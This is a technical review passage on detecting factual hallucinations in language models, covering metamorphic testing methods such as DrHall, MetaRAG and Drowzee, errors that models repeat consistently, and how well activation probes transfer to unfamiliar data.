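DrHall asks a model the same question in different ways and compares the answers. Its developers argue in *Detecting and Reducing the Factual Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2025) that a model is more likely to change a hallucinated answer than a correct one when it reaches the answer in a different way. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, reports that DrHall has six basic relations and three combined ones. They include having the model reason step by step, asking the question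 in several languages and adding outside information to the prompt.

Suppose a model answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, but "Canberra" when prompted to reason step by step or asked in French. The last two answers contradict the first, so the test flags the first as wrong. A vote among the three also produces the right answer, whereas MetaQA can only flag the wrong one. However, voting can replace a right answer with a wrong one if the model is less accurate in French than in English.

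DrHall outperformed existing methods on three datasets covering ordinary language and code, often by a large margin. The relations that use step-by-step reasoning and translation require only the model. The relation that adds information requires an outside source, but it is the most likely to expose an error that the model makes in every language.

### One claim against a document

Sok, Luz and Haddam (2025), in *MetaRAG*, adapted MetaQA to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents that the software has fetched. MetaRAG needs those documents as its outside source. It works as follows:

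1. A model splits the answer into small claims that can each be checked separately.
2. For each claim, a model writes several versions with the same meaning and equally many with the opposite meaning.
3. A judge model compares each version with the documents. It answers Yes if they support the version, No if they contradict it and Not Sure if they do neither.
4. The software gives points as in MetaQA and averages them for each claim. The answer's score is the highest score of any of its claims.

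Sok and colleagues give the example of a user who asks whether pregnant women can take ibuprofen for back pain. The model answers that ibuprofen is safe throughout pregnancy, but the document warns against it in the third trimester. With two versions of each kind, the check might go like this:

| Version of the claim | Meaning | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen is safe at every stage of pregnancy | Same | No | 1 |
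| Pregnant women can safely take ibuprofen in all trimesters | Same | No | 1 |
| Ibuprofen is not safe throughout pregnancy | Opposite | Yes | 1 |
| Ibuprofen is harmful throughout pregnancy | Opposite | Not Sure | 0.5 |

The claim scores 3.5 ÷ 4, or 0.88, well above the threshold of 0.5. The last version loses half a point because it isn't an exact negation, and the document warns only about the third trimester. (Sok and colleagues give this claim an illustrative score of 0.92. Their formula can't produce that number with two or five versions of each kind, the only settings they tested.)

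The judge doesn't need any knowledge of ibuprofen, because it only has to read the document. MetaRAG can catch even a misconception that the model repeats consistently, if the document contradicts it. If the document itself is wrong, MetaRAG misses the error.

MetaRAG may miss claims that the documents don't mention. Every verdict on such a claim should be Not Sure, which gives a score of exactly 0.5, the default threshold. Sok and colleagues write in one place that MetaRAG flags an answer if its score exceeds the threshold, and in another that reaching the threshold is enough. Only the second rule would flag these claims at the default setting. The researchers suggest a threshold of 0.3 for sensitive topics such as pregnancy and asylum law, but they did not test it.

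The researchers tested MetaRAG on 67 answers from a chatbot that drew on 23 internal company documents. Human annotators had labelled 31 of the answers as hallucinations. The researchers tried 26 combinations of models and settings, then ran four of the best another five times each. The best of these averaged a precision of 0.92, a recall of 0.96 and an F1 of 0.94, whereas flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.63. It caught about 30 of the 31 hallucinations and raised two or three false alarms.

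That is a strong result, but it comes from only 67 answers, and the researchers chose the settings on those same answers. They also didn't compare MetaRAG with the obvious simpler method of having the judge check each original claim against the documents once. So, as with MetaQA, it is unclear how much the rewordings and negations contribute.

### Questions derived from known facts

Li, Li and colleagues (2024) started from facts instead of answers in *HalluVault*. They later renamed their framework and described it in *Drowzee* (2024). The software collects about 1.6 million facts from Wikipedia and its companion database Wikidata, and derives new ones with five logical rules.

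| Rule | Known facts | Derived fact |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Kyoto is in Japan | "Kyoto is not in Japan" is false |
| Symmetry | Haruki Murakami is a different person from Haruki Uemura | Uemura is a different person from Murakami |
| Inverse | Richard Brautigan influenced Murakami | Murakami was influenced by Brautigan |
| Transitivity | The Golden Pavilion is in Kyoto, and Kyoto is in Japan | The Golden Pavilion is in Japan |
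| Composition | Two people each served in the First World War | They took part in the same war |

The software turns the derived facts into questions with known yes-or-no answers. The model has to answer and list the facts it used, and the software compares this list with the facts behind the question. It measures the overlap separately for the entities (such as people and places) and for the relations between them:

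overlap = items in both lists ÷ distinct items in the two lists together

If either overlap is below 0.8, the test counts the answer as a hallucination. This can catch a correct answer given for false reasons. When Li and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B whether General Dmitry Karbyshev and the physicist Louis Bernacchi had taken part in the same war, it correctly said yes. But it also wrote that Karbyshev, who died in 1945, was born in 1960 and had fought in Chechnya.

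The same formula can flag a correct answer as a hallucination when the model lists more true relations than the question needs. If a question rests on four relations and the model lists those four plus two other true ones, the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67, which is low enough to be flagged. Li and colleagues nevertheless estimate that 99.6% of the flags are right. They checked 270 answers, found no errors and applied Laplace's rule of succession, which gives (270 + 1) ÷ (270 + 2). But they had used the same 270 answers to choose the threshold, so the estimate is probably too high.

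They tested six models on 7,200 questions. The hallucination rate was 24.7% for GPT-4, 42.1% for GPT-3.5 and 59.8% for the worst model. Faulty reasoning accounted for about half of the hallucinations and false facts for about 40%. All six models are long out of date, so the method now matters more than the rates.

Drowzee uses Wikipedia as its ground truth, so it can catch a misconception even when the model repeats it consistently. However, it can check only answers to the questions it generates. A developer can use it to find out that a model is weak in astronomy, for example, but not to check an answer that a user has just received.

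### When a broken relation is a false alarm

A test that compares a model's outputs only with one another can show that they disagree, but not which is wrong. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) describes a case from its testing tool. GPT-4o was given a sentence saying that glaciers form in an area called a cirque, then asked which features glaciers form. It answered "unknown", which was correct because the sentence doesn't cover that. When the tool added spaces to the input, GPT-4o answered "cirque". Extra spaces should not change the answer, so the test found a real fault, but the original answer was right.

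The researchers built the tool for *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They searched 1,024 papers, collected 191 metamorphic relations and implemented 36 of them. Three models broke these relations in 18% of 561,267 tests. The failure rate was 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama 3 and 21% for Hermes 2. It ranged from zero for some relations to 80% for one in which swapping two entities should reverse the relationship between them.

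Their datasets included reference answers, so they could also check the original answers. In about 27% of the tests, the relation held even though the original answer was wrong. In another 11%, the model broke the relation even though the original answer was right. The table below, calculated from the study's figures, shows how often the models broke a relation in each task.

| Task | Original answer wrong | Original answer right |
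|---|---|---|
| Answering a question about a passage | 13% | 12% |
| Deciding whether one sentence implies another | 21% | 18% |
| Rating the sentiment of a text | 28% | 27% |
| Naming the relation between two entities | 34% | 31% |

Within each task, the models broke relations almost as often when the original answer was right as when it was wrong, so a single broken relation was very little evidence about the original answer. These figures average over all the relations, and some relations may work better than others. Many of them also damage the input, for example with typing errors, so it isn't surprising that the mistake is often in the answer to the changed input. MetaQA may partly avoid this problem because it averages ten verdicts on the original answer itself.

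In the glacier example, at least one of the two outputs was wrong, but about 38% of the broken relations in a hand-checked sample involved no real fault. Cho and colleagues report that this share ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. The sample contained about three cases for each combination of model, task and relation, regardless of how often the model broke that relation, so a developer could see a higher or lower share in practice.

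The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty change to the input. For example, one metamorphic relation requires the answer to stay the same after a misspelling, but the software turned "capital" into "apitpul", which few readers would recognise. Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. The tool used a small language model to measure how similar two outputs were in meaning, and it often failed to recognise that two differently worded outputs both meant the answer was unknown. This caused 31% of the false alarms in question answering. When the task was to name relations, 24% of the false alarms arose because several answers were correct. Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I, so a model that gives one answer and then the other has made no mistake.

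Repeating the test doesn't filter out these false alarms. The researchers ran the failed tests nine more times. Among the cases they had checked by hand, 46% of the false alarms caused by faulty inputs recurred in all ten runs, but only 21% of the real errors did. This is because the same faulty input is used in every run, while the model may not repeat its mistake. Keeping only the failures that recur every time would therefore discard most of the real errors and keep many of the false alarms.

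Terragni suggests that teams rerun the same tests whenever they change the model or the prompt, and look for a rise in the failure rate. False alarms matter less in this use. If they stay about as common, a rise points to a real change, even though any single failure may be a false alarm.

### Errors that survive every version

A false alarm takes someone time to check, but an error that a model repeats in every version raises no alarm, so nobody checks it. Zheng and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of tests that rely on consistent meaning, including DrHall and MetaQA.

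In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave two versions of Llama 3 8B a multiple-choice question about a pregnant woman with fever and joint pain whose doctors test her for Lyme disease. They repeated the question with the options shuffled. The base version's answer changed with the order of the options, so a consistency test would have caught its error. The test would have missed the error of the version trained to follow instructions, which chose tetracycline every time despite the drug's known risks in pregnancy.

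To find out how common such errors are, Ganesh and colleagues ran 16 models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They kept each question the same but changed the structure of the prompt, for instance by adding instructions or sample questions. They measured ambiguity, the share of questions on which a model's answer changed at least once.

On TruthfulQA, GPT-NeoX 20B answered 20% of the questions correctly and changed its answer on 23%. It therefore gave the same answer every time on the other 77%. At most 20 percentage points of these can be correct, so it repeated the same wrong answer on at least 57% of all questions, which is at least 71% of its errors. For Llama 2 13B, the same calculation gives at least 67% of errors.

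The pattern was different for medical questions. On the Med-HALT benchmark, GPT-NeoX answered 29% of the questions correctly, and its answer changed on 52%. By the same calculation, between 26% and 67% of its errors never changed. Ganesh and colleagues describe the errors on this benchmark as mostly random.

The share of fixed errors thus depends heavily on the subject. TruthfulQA's questions are about popular misconceptions, which models can learn from many sources, so a high share is unsurprising. The models are also old, and a multiple-choice test gives a model only a few options to switch between.

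Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied free-form answers instead. They call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 sampled answers all share its meaning. They counted these errors in nine Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

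The absolute numbers depend on the sampling temperature, which was 0.5. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives a wrong answer 90% of the time and the right one 10% of the time. All 15 samples would then repeat the wrong answer about 21% of the time. At 0.5, the probability of the wrong answer rises to 98.8%, and all 15 samples repeat it about 83% of the time. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues call self-consistent would therefore vary between samples at a higher temperature.

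They then tested several detectors separately on self-consistent errors and on all other errors. The table gives AUCs averaged over four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and both question sets.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.66 | 0.79 |
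| Probe on the model | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Probes on the model and on a second model | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Semantic entropy is excellent at detecting errors that vary, but worse than guessing at detecting self-consistent errors. This follows almost directly from the definition, because Tan and colleagues selected self-consistent errors for their lack of variation, while some correct answers do vary. The other detectors also did worse on self-consistent errors, which the definition doesn't guarantee. The probes did best, but they had an advantage because the researchers trained them separately for each type of error.

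### Asking for a verdict, or asking another model

MetaQA asks the model for a judgement instead of another answer, which may expose some of these errors. In tests by Tan and colleagues, asking a model whether its answer was true had an AUC of 0.66 on self-consistent errors, so the model's judgement still contained some information about errors it had repeated 15 times. MetaQA also had higher recall than SelfCheckGPT on GPT-4o's TruthfulQA errors, which gives the idea some further support.

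Neither result shows that negation itself helps. Tan and colleagues tested only one question about the original answer, and Yang and colleagues didn't test MetaQA without its negations. Negation guards against a judge that agrees with everything, but a model that firmly holds a misconception will probably reject the negations too.

A second model might be more useful, because different models often make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. *Verification Mirage* also found that models were more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models.

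But a second model might not catch the other 90%. Llama may have given a different wrong answer, or varied between several. It might also accept a plausible answer that it would never have produced itself. The overlap is probably larger for popular misconceptions, since models trained on similar web pages can learn the same myths.

Tan and colleagues ran each answer through the second model and trained a probe on its activations instead of using its verdicts. They then combined this probe's score with that of the probe on the first model, which raised the average AUC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86.

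On science questions that Qwen2.5 7B had answered, most of the gain came from using a larger model. A probe on Qwen had an AUC of 0.825, one on Llama 3.1 70B had 0.874, and combining the two gave 0.879, so Qwen's activations added almost nothing. A probe on the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B had 0.813. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe can check another model's text, and these results suggest that this holds for self-consistent errors too.

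There is less evidence on using a second model that gives its verdicts in words. Sok and colleagues tried a panel of four judges in MetaRAG, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The best combination of settings with the panel had an average F1 of 0.940, compared with 0.936 for the best with GPT-4.1 as the only judge, although the two also differed in other settings. A panel may help little when every judge reads the same document. It could help more in MetaQA, where the judge has to rely on what it has learned, but Yang and colleagues always used the same model to answer and to judge.

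If both models share a misconception, the test needs an outside source that contains the right fact. Ganesh and colleagues found that retrieving documents reduced hallucinations overall but made some answers less consistent, because the software may fetch different documents when the prompt changes. A test that rewords the question may then flag two answers as contradictory even though each matches the document it was based on. MetaRAG avoids this by checking every version of a claim against the same documents.

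## How probes perform on data unlike their training data

A metamorphic test needs labelled answers only to set a threshold, but a probe learns what to detect from its training data. Data are out of distribution for a probe if they differ from that training data, for example in subject, length or format. Most practical use is out of distribution, because chatbot users rarely ask benchmark questions.

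### How a probe learns a shortcut

Training rewards any pattern that separates wrong answers from right ones, whatever its cause. Suppose a company labels 500 answers about its products, 10% of them wrong, and 500 about tax law, 80% of them wrong. A probe that detects only the subject and flags every tax answer classifies 85% of these answers correctly. If the company then uses the probe in a chatbot for tax questions, it flags every answer, right or wrong.

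Dubanowska and colleagues found a shortcut of this kind in RAGTruth, whose answers come from three tasks. The model answers everyday questions from supplied text, summarises news, or describes a business from structured data. The last task, called data-to-text, uses prompts in JSON, a data format full of braces and quotation marks, and it produces by far the most hallucinations. The study's figures for Llama 2 7B fit these counts for the test answers:

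| Task | Hallucinations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text | 123 | 27 |
| Question answering | 52 | 98 |
| Summaries | 51 | 99 |
| Total | 226 | 224 |

The researchers tried a rule that flags every data-to-text answer and nothing else. It catches 123 of the 226 hallucinations, a recall of 0.544, and wrongly flags 27 of the 224 correct answers, a false positive rate of 0.121. For a detector that gives only two different scores:

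AUC = 0.5 + (recall − false positive rate) ÷ 2

The rule scores 0.712 even though it doesn't use the answer. ReDeEP, which combines attention scores with the shift that each feed-forward step causes, had an AUC of 0.733. The table shows the scores for each task separately.

| Detector | Question answering | Data-to-text | Summaries | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task rule | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.712 |
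| ReDeEP | 0.636 | 0.395 | 0.577 | 0.733 |
| SAPLMA | 0.570 | 0.548 | 0.596 | 0.749 |
| Linear probe | 0.690 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.795 |

ReDeEP's overall AUC is higher than its AUC on any single task. This is possible because AUC compares every hallucination with every correct answer, and 73% of these pairs mix answers from different tasks. The figures imply that ReDeEP ranked about 80% of the mixed pairs correctly but only 55% of the pairs within a task. Only the within-task comparisons matter to someone who wants to check summaries.

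The linear probe beat ReDeEP on each task, but mixing the tasks inflates the probe's overall AUC too. Dubanowska and colleagues also trained a linear probe to recognise the JSON task from the model's activations, and it reached an AUC of 1.0. Hallucination probes could therefore easily use the task as a shortcut, though this result doesn't prove that they do. *PARALLAX* reports even weaker results on RAGTruth, where none of 22 detection methods did significantly better than chance.

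### From RAGTruth to SQuAD

When Dubanowska and colleagues tested a linear probe trained on RAGTruth, its AUC fell from 0.795 on RAGTruth to 0.514 on SQuAD. SQuAD's questions about short passages closely resemble RAGTruth's question-answering task, but training on that task alone didn't help (AUC 0.509). A linear probe trained on SQuAD itself reached 0.686, so the activations do contain a usable signal for SQuAD. A probe trained on SQuAD and tested on RAGTruth had an AUC of 0.448.

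ReDeEP has a similar problem, because someone has to tune its settings on labelled data. On Dolly, another set of answers based on documents, its AUC for Llama 3 8B was 0.622 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.501 with settings tuned on RAGTruth.

The linear probe may have done somewhat better than its AUC of 0.514 indicates. Its AUC often matches its recall to four decimal places, which suggests that the researchers computed both from its yes-or-no flags instead of its scores. If all of a probe's scores rise by the same amount on new data, it may flag every answer. The AUC computed from those flags is exactly 0.5, even if the scores still rank the answers as well as before. A new threshold would fix this, as it partly did for SAPLMA (section 3).

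SAPLMA's own results don't have this flaw. It flagged every answer on SQuAD but still had an AUC of 0.552, so the AUC must have been calculated from its scores. The drop from 0.749 to 0.552 is large, so the main conclusion probably holds. Part of the drop may reflect different labelling standards, since people labelled RAGTruth and a Llama 3 70B judge labelled SQuAD.

### Negated statements

An older finding concerns a much smaller change to the data, from affirmative statements to negated ones. Suppose a probe is trained only on affirmative statements, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". It could learn to measure how closely the model associates the two names, since a strong association goes with a true statement. In "Paris is not in France", the association may be just as strong, but the statement is false. Such a probe would be right about every affirmative statement,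 wrong about every negated one, and no better than guessing on an even mixture.

In *Still no lie detector for language models* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann tested SAPLMA on negated sentences, and its accuracy fell to chance, according to Dubanowska and colleagues. SAPLMA may therefore have learned something like "true and contains no negation", which matches "true" on every example in training data without negations.

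Contrast-Consistent Search, which trains a probe without labels, was supposed to avoid this, but it turned out to detect the presence of the word "not". The method looks for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation get opposite values, as they should if the direction represents truth. A direction that represents the presence of "not" also fits, because the word's presence differs between a statement and its negation.

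These tests used short, artificial sentences, and a model's answers to trivia questions seldom contain negations. Negations are common in other uses, such as customer service, where a chatbot might answer, "The warranty does not cover water damage."

### CLAP on unfamiliar facts

Suresh and colleagues write that CLAP, which uses attention to combine all the model's layers, "maintains high reliability" out of distribution. They tested this with TriviaQA, Natural Questions and three sets of facts from Wikidata: the countries of cities, the birth dates of players and the casts of films. Training on one of these five sets and testing on another gives twenty pairs.

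The researchers compared CLAP with semantic entropy probes and with four ways of using separate linear probes on the layers. The table shows CLAP's average percentage gain in AUC over each.

| CLAP's gain over | Llama 7B | Alpaca 7B | Vicuna 7B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 4.9 | 0.9 | 5.1 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| Best layer on validation data | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 3.6 | −1.6 |
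| Most confident layer | 4.9 | 1.1 | −1.8 | 1.4 | −2.2 |
| Majority vote | 1.7 | 1.3 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 45.2 | 18.0 | 35.6 | 25.1 | 15.1 |

CLAP was ahead in 22 of the 25 comparisons, but its average lead over the best single layer was only 1.4%. A gain of that size would raise an AUC of 0.60 to 0.608. Relative gains also don't show whether any of these probes is good enough to use.

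Absolute AUCs appear only in the tests of CLAP's design. For Llama 7B, CLAP scored 0.820 when trained and tested on TriviaQA, and 0.866 when trained and tested on Natural Questions. When tested on city facts instead, it scored 0.574 and 0.558 respectively, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

These two pairs may be among the harder ones. For Llama 7B, CLAP's average gain over semantic entropy probes was 45%, so if those probes did no worse than guessing (an AUC of 0.5), CLAP's average AUC was at least about 0.73. Results also depend on the model. For Gemma 2B, a CLAP probe trained on TriviaQA had an AUC of 0.790 on city facts, higher than its 0.763 on TriviaQA.

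The evidence that attention across layers helps is weak here too. The version of CLAP without attention, using the full activations, scored 0.575 and 0.539 on the same two transfers for Llama 7B. CLAP scored 0.001 lower on one and 0.019 higher on the other, and both differences are within the variation between training runs.

One possible reason for the poor transfer is that Suresh and colleagues labelled the TriviaQA and Natural Questions answers by word overlap, which penalises long answers. A probe trained on these labels may partly learn to detect length, which would help little on city facts, where most answers are probably short. Nobody has tested this explanation by retraining CLAP with better labels.

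### Probes that kept working

The entity probes of Obeso and colleagues did much better on new data. The researchers trained them on long answers about many subjects, then tested them on two datasets not used in training, HealthBench (medical prompts) and MATH (mathematics problems).

| Test data | Llama 3.1 8B, linear | Llama 3.3 70B, linear | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | Llama 3.3 70B, best uncertainty measure |
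|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (familiar) | 0.854 | 0.867 | 0.905 | 0.714 |
| HealthBench | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.906 | 0.647 |
| MATH | 0.845 | 0.864 | 0.875 | 0.793 |

The linear probes performed no worse on medical prompts. At a false positive rate of 10%, the probe on the 70B model caught 65% of the false entities. This is the best evidence that a probe can work on a subject it wasn't trained on.

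This is a fairly easy test, though, because the medical answers are long and full of entities, like the training answers, and differ mainly in subject. Claude also labelled the entities in both sets, so a probe that has learned some of Claude's mistakes scores well on both.

The result on MATH is more surprising, because a wrong solution need not contain a false entity. Obeso and colleagues suggest that the probes may have learned a broader signal of correctness. But they scored each solution by its highest token score, so longer solutions had more chances of a high score. Hard problems tend to have longer solutions and are more often solved incorrectly, so length alone could produce part of the AUC. The baselines did not include length. For the 8B model, semantic entropy did slightly better than the linear probe, at 0.852 against 0.845.

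### More data, or more kinds of data

The amount of training data doesn't explain why these probes did so much better than the others. Obeso and colleagues trained theirs on about 25,000 answers. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 643,000 to 1.22 million examples, all from TriviaQA. Their best type of probe had AUCs between 0.57 and 0.74 on two other question sets. The models they probed were smaller, with 2 to 3 billion parameters, but Obeso and colleagues found little difference between models with 8 billion and 70 billion.

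There is better evidence for training probes on varied data. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.39 to 0.66 for probes trained only on TruthfulQA and tested on science questions, common-sense questions and claims about facts in Wikipedia. Probes trained on each of those sets worked well on that set, so the signal existed but lay in a different direction. Training on three sets and testing on a fourth improved transfer for all five instruction-tuned models. For Mistral 7B, the AUC rose by 0.42 on science questions and 0.33 on common-sense questions.

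TruthfulQA is an extreme training set because its wrong answers are popular misconceptions. A probe trained on it might learn to treat familiar-sounding claims as false, which is usually a mistake on other datasets. That could explain AUCs below 0.5. But *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) and *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) both cite earlier work in which training on more than 40 datasets improved transfer, so the benefit of varied training data isn't limited to TruthfulQA.

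In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) insert a few trainable vectors, often five, among the vectors of the input tokens and run the unchanged model on them all. Training adjusts these vectors together with the weights of a linear probe, so that the model's activations become easier to classify.

PEP worked well on data like its training data. The researchers tested it on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters, using trivia, school mathematics and medical exam questions, and it clearly beat an ordinary linear probe in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. For the largest model, PEP's AUC on medical questions was 0.838, compared with 0.737 for the linear probe. The researchers then switched to Gemma 3 12B, trained on two of the three sets and tested on the third.

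| Set left out of training | Linear probe | PEP |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.549 | 0.625 |
| Medical exams (MedQA) | 0.512 | 0.527 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.568 | 0.516 |

Both methods performed close to chance, except for PEP on trivia. A trivia answer is a short phrase, a medical answer is a single letter, and a mathematical answer is a worked solution, so a probe trained on two of these is unlikely to learn anything that applies to the third.

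Probes transfer much more easily between similar tasks. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) trained a probe on one of two mathematics sets, GSM8K and the harder OlympiadBench, and used it on the other to decide when the model should give up. The probe trained on GSM8K did almost as well on OlympiadBench as a probe trained on OlympiadBench itself.

### World facts, documents and labels

The studies also differ in the kind of hallucination they cover. Obeso and colleagues looked for factually false claims, while RAGTruth and SQuAD concern answers that a supplied document doesn't support. Perhaps a model represents factual errors more uniformly, although this doesn't fully fit with CLAP's poor transfer between sets of world facts.

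Some probes for unsupported answers also transfer well. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes on RAGTruth, using four models that read answers they hadn't written, and tested them on HaluEval. The AUCs were 0.837 to 0.943 for question answering, but only 0.682 to 0.804 for dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 for summaries. RAGTruth contains summaries but no dialogue, so having the same task in both datasets doesn't guarantee good transfer. HaluEval's wrong answers also tend to be worded differently from the right ones (section 2), which may have made the question-answering test too easy. A proper comparison of the two kinds of hallucination would use the same model, subjects and labelling method for both, and none of these studies does that.

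Bhandari and colleagues tested the effect of labels directly. They appended the word "True" or "False" to each answer and trained a non-linear probe to predict whether that word was right. Each answer appears equally often with the right word and the wrong word, so length or style alone can't predict the label. The table compares this probe with an ordinary one that reads the end of the answer. The researchers trained both only on TriviaQA.

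| Model | HaluEval: ordinary labels | HaluEval: balanced labels | PopQA: ordinary labels | PopQA: balanced labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.654 | 0.745 | 0.541 | 0.653 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.710 | 0.642 | 0.678 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.607 | 0.678 | 0.585 | 0.573 |

Balanced labels did better in five of the six comparisons, by an average of 0.05 over all six. On TriviaQA, ordinary labels did better for Gemma and Llama, as expected if probes trained on them exploit shortcuts that work only on that dataset.

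But the new labels don't rule out shortcuts. Suppose 70% of short answers are correct and 70% of long ones are wrong. A probe that treats "True" as the right word after a short answer and "False" as the right word after a long one is right 70% of the time without any information about the facts. A non-linear probe can do this just by combining the answer's length with the added word. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Such a shortcut could also explain why their non-linear probes beat linear ones by 0.05 to 0.10 on TriviaQA, even though Lee and colleagues found that simple linear probes suffice.

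The two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole gain. Testing an ordinary probe that reads the added word would separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the token. Of the explanations so far, variety of training data has the most direct support, label quality has some, and the difference between world facts and documents is still a guess.

### One signal or many?

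If there were one general signal of error in a model, any good probe should find it. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained linear probes on different datasets and compared their weights w and v by cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = w·v ÷ (length of w × length of v)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two directions point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Most pairs had a similarity below 0.5, and probes transferred only between tasks whose directions were similar. The paper's title overstates this, since a similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, while two random directions in 4,096 dimensions almost always have a similarity within 0.05 of zero. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* proposes that models have both general and task-specific directions. If so, a probe trained on one dataset can achieve a high AUC with a task-specific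 direction, and only varied training data force it to use a general one.

Studies of single neurons also disagree. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers on small sets of feed-forward neurons in five models. The average AUC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. However, their six domains include the sentiment of financial news, moral judgements and security flaws in code. A wrong answer there is a misclassification, which few people would call a hallucination, so a classifier trained on trivia would be expected to miss it.

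*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) used three sets of factual questions instead. On Gemma 3 4B, probes trained on any one set did better than chance on each of the other two. None of the neurons selected for biomedical questions were also selected for Google searches, so two probes can rely on different neurons and still detect something in common.

When *CHORD* applied probes trained on one 8-billion-parameter model directly to the activations of another, their AUCs fell to nearly 0.5, as expected, because the same position in the vector means something different in each model. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe can still check another model's text if the probe's own model reads it. Mrykhin and Malykh confirmed this on TriviaQA with Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Their largest detector, on Qwen3 32B, was usually the best at checking any model's answers, although each detector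 generally did best on its own model's answers.

### Checks before trusting a probe

The first step is to measure how well obvious shortcuts predict hallucinations. A developer can compute the AUC using only the task, only the answer's length, or a small classifier given only the text. If answer length has an AUC of 0.78, a probe with an AUC of 0.80 adds very little. Dubanowska and colleagues also recommend comparing any complex detector with a plain linear probe.

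Researchers should report results separately for each task and test enough hallucinated and correct answers in each. With 100 of each, a detector that guesses at random has an AUC between 0.42 and 0.58 about 95% of the time. The answers in RAGTruth's data-to-text test are split 123 to 27, which widens the range to between 0.38 and 0.62. ReDeEP's AUC of 0.395 on that test is within this range, so it could be due to chance rather than a tendency to score correct answers as more likely to be hallucinated.

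At least one test set should come from a different source than the training data, because a random portion of the same dataset contains the same shortcuts. The developer should keep the old threshold for this test and report both the false positive rate and the AUC, since either can be poor when the other is good. Labelling some answers from the intended use also helps. In *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025), a detector that selects parts of the feed-forward network was generally more accurate with 30 labelled examples from the target dataset than with the whole training set of another dataset.

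For the negation check, the developer takes a few hundred statements with known truth values, writes an exact negation of each and swaps the labels. The probe should do about as well on the negated statements as on the originals. If its AUC is 0.9 on the originals and 0.2 on the negations, it is responding to something each statement shares with its negation instead of whether the statement is true.

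## Choosing a detector by access, delay, cost and false alarms

A probe that works on new data and on negated statements can still be the wrong choice for a particular service. The developer may have no access to the activations, users may not want to wait, or checking false alarms may take more time than the detector saves. The table compares the main options. "Resampling" covers methods such as SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy.

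| | Single-layer probe | CLAP | Streaming entity probe | MetaQA | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | White-box | White-box | White-box | Black-box | Black-box, or grey-box for versions that use probabilities |
| Labels needed | A few thousand answers | Several answers to each of a few thousand questions | Thousands of long answers with every entity labelled | A few hundred answers, to choose the threshold | A few hundred answers, to choose the threshold |
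| When the verdict comes | After the answer, or before it if the probe reads the end of the question | After the answer | During the answer, about one token late | After two more rounds of model calls | After the software has sampled and compared more answers |
| Extra computation | Almost none | Under 1% of the work for one token | Almost none | About 12 model calls | 5 to 20 more answers, plus the comparisons |
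| What it flags | Whole answer | Whole answer | Tokens | Whole short answer | Whole answer, or single sentences with SelfCheckGPT |
| Main weakness | Learns shortcuts from its training data | Learns the same shortcuts, with no clear gain over a well-chosen layer | Misses false claims about real entities | Misses errors that the model also accepts as true | Misses errors that the model repeats |

A developer who needs to locate an error should choose a detector that scores tokens or sentences. As *Mycelium* points out, software can combine these scores into a verdict on the whole answer, but a detector that gives only a verdict needs another step to locate the error.

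### Comparing accuracy

The table has no row for accuracy because scores from different papers can't be ranked against each other. The best entity probe had an AUC of 0.905 on long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, with labels from Claude. CLAP averaged 0.781 on short answers from Llama 7B, with labels based mostly on word overlap. MetaQA's result for GPT-4o is an F1 of 0.584, which is a different measure from AUC.

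*Mycelium* gives an example in which the same prediction scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether annotators marked characters, words, entities or sentences and on the measure paired with each unit. People also score poorly on the strictest measure, which requires boundaries to match exactly. On 154 examples, the passages that one annotator marked had an average F1 of only 0.29 on this measure against the majority of the other annotators.

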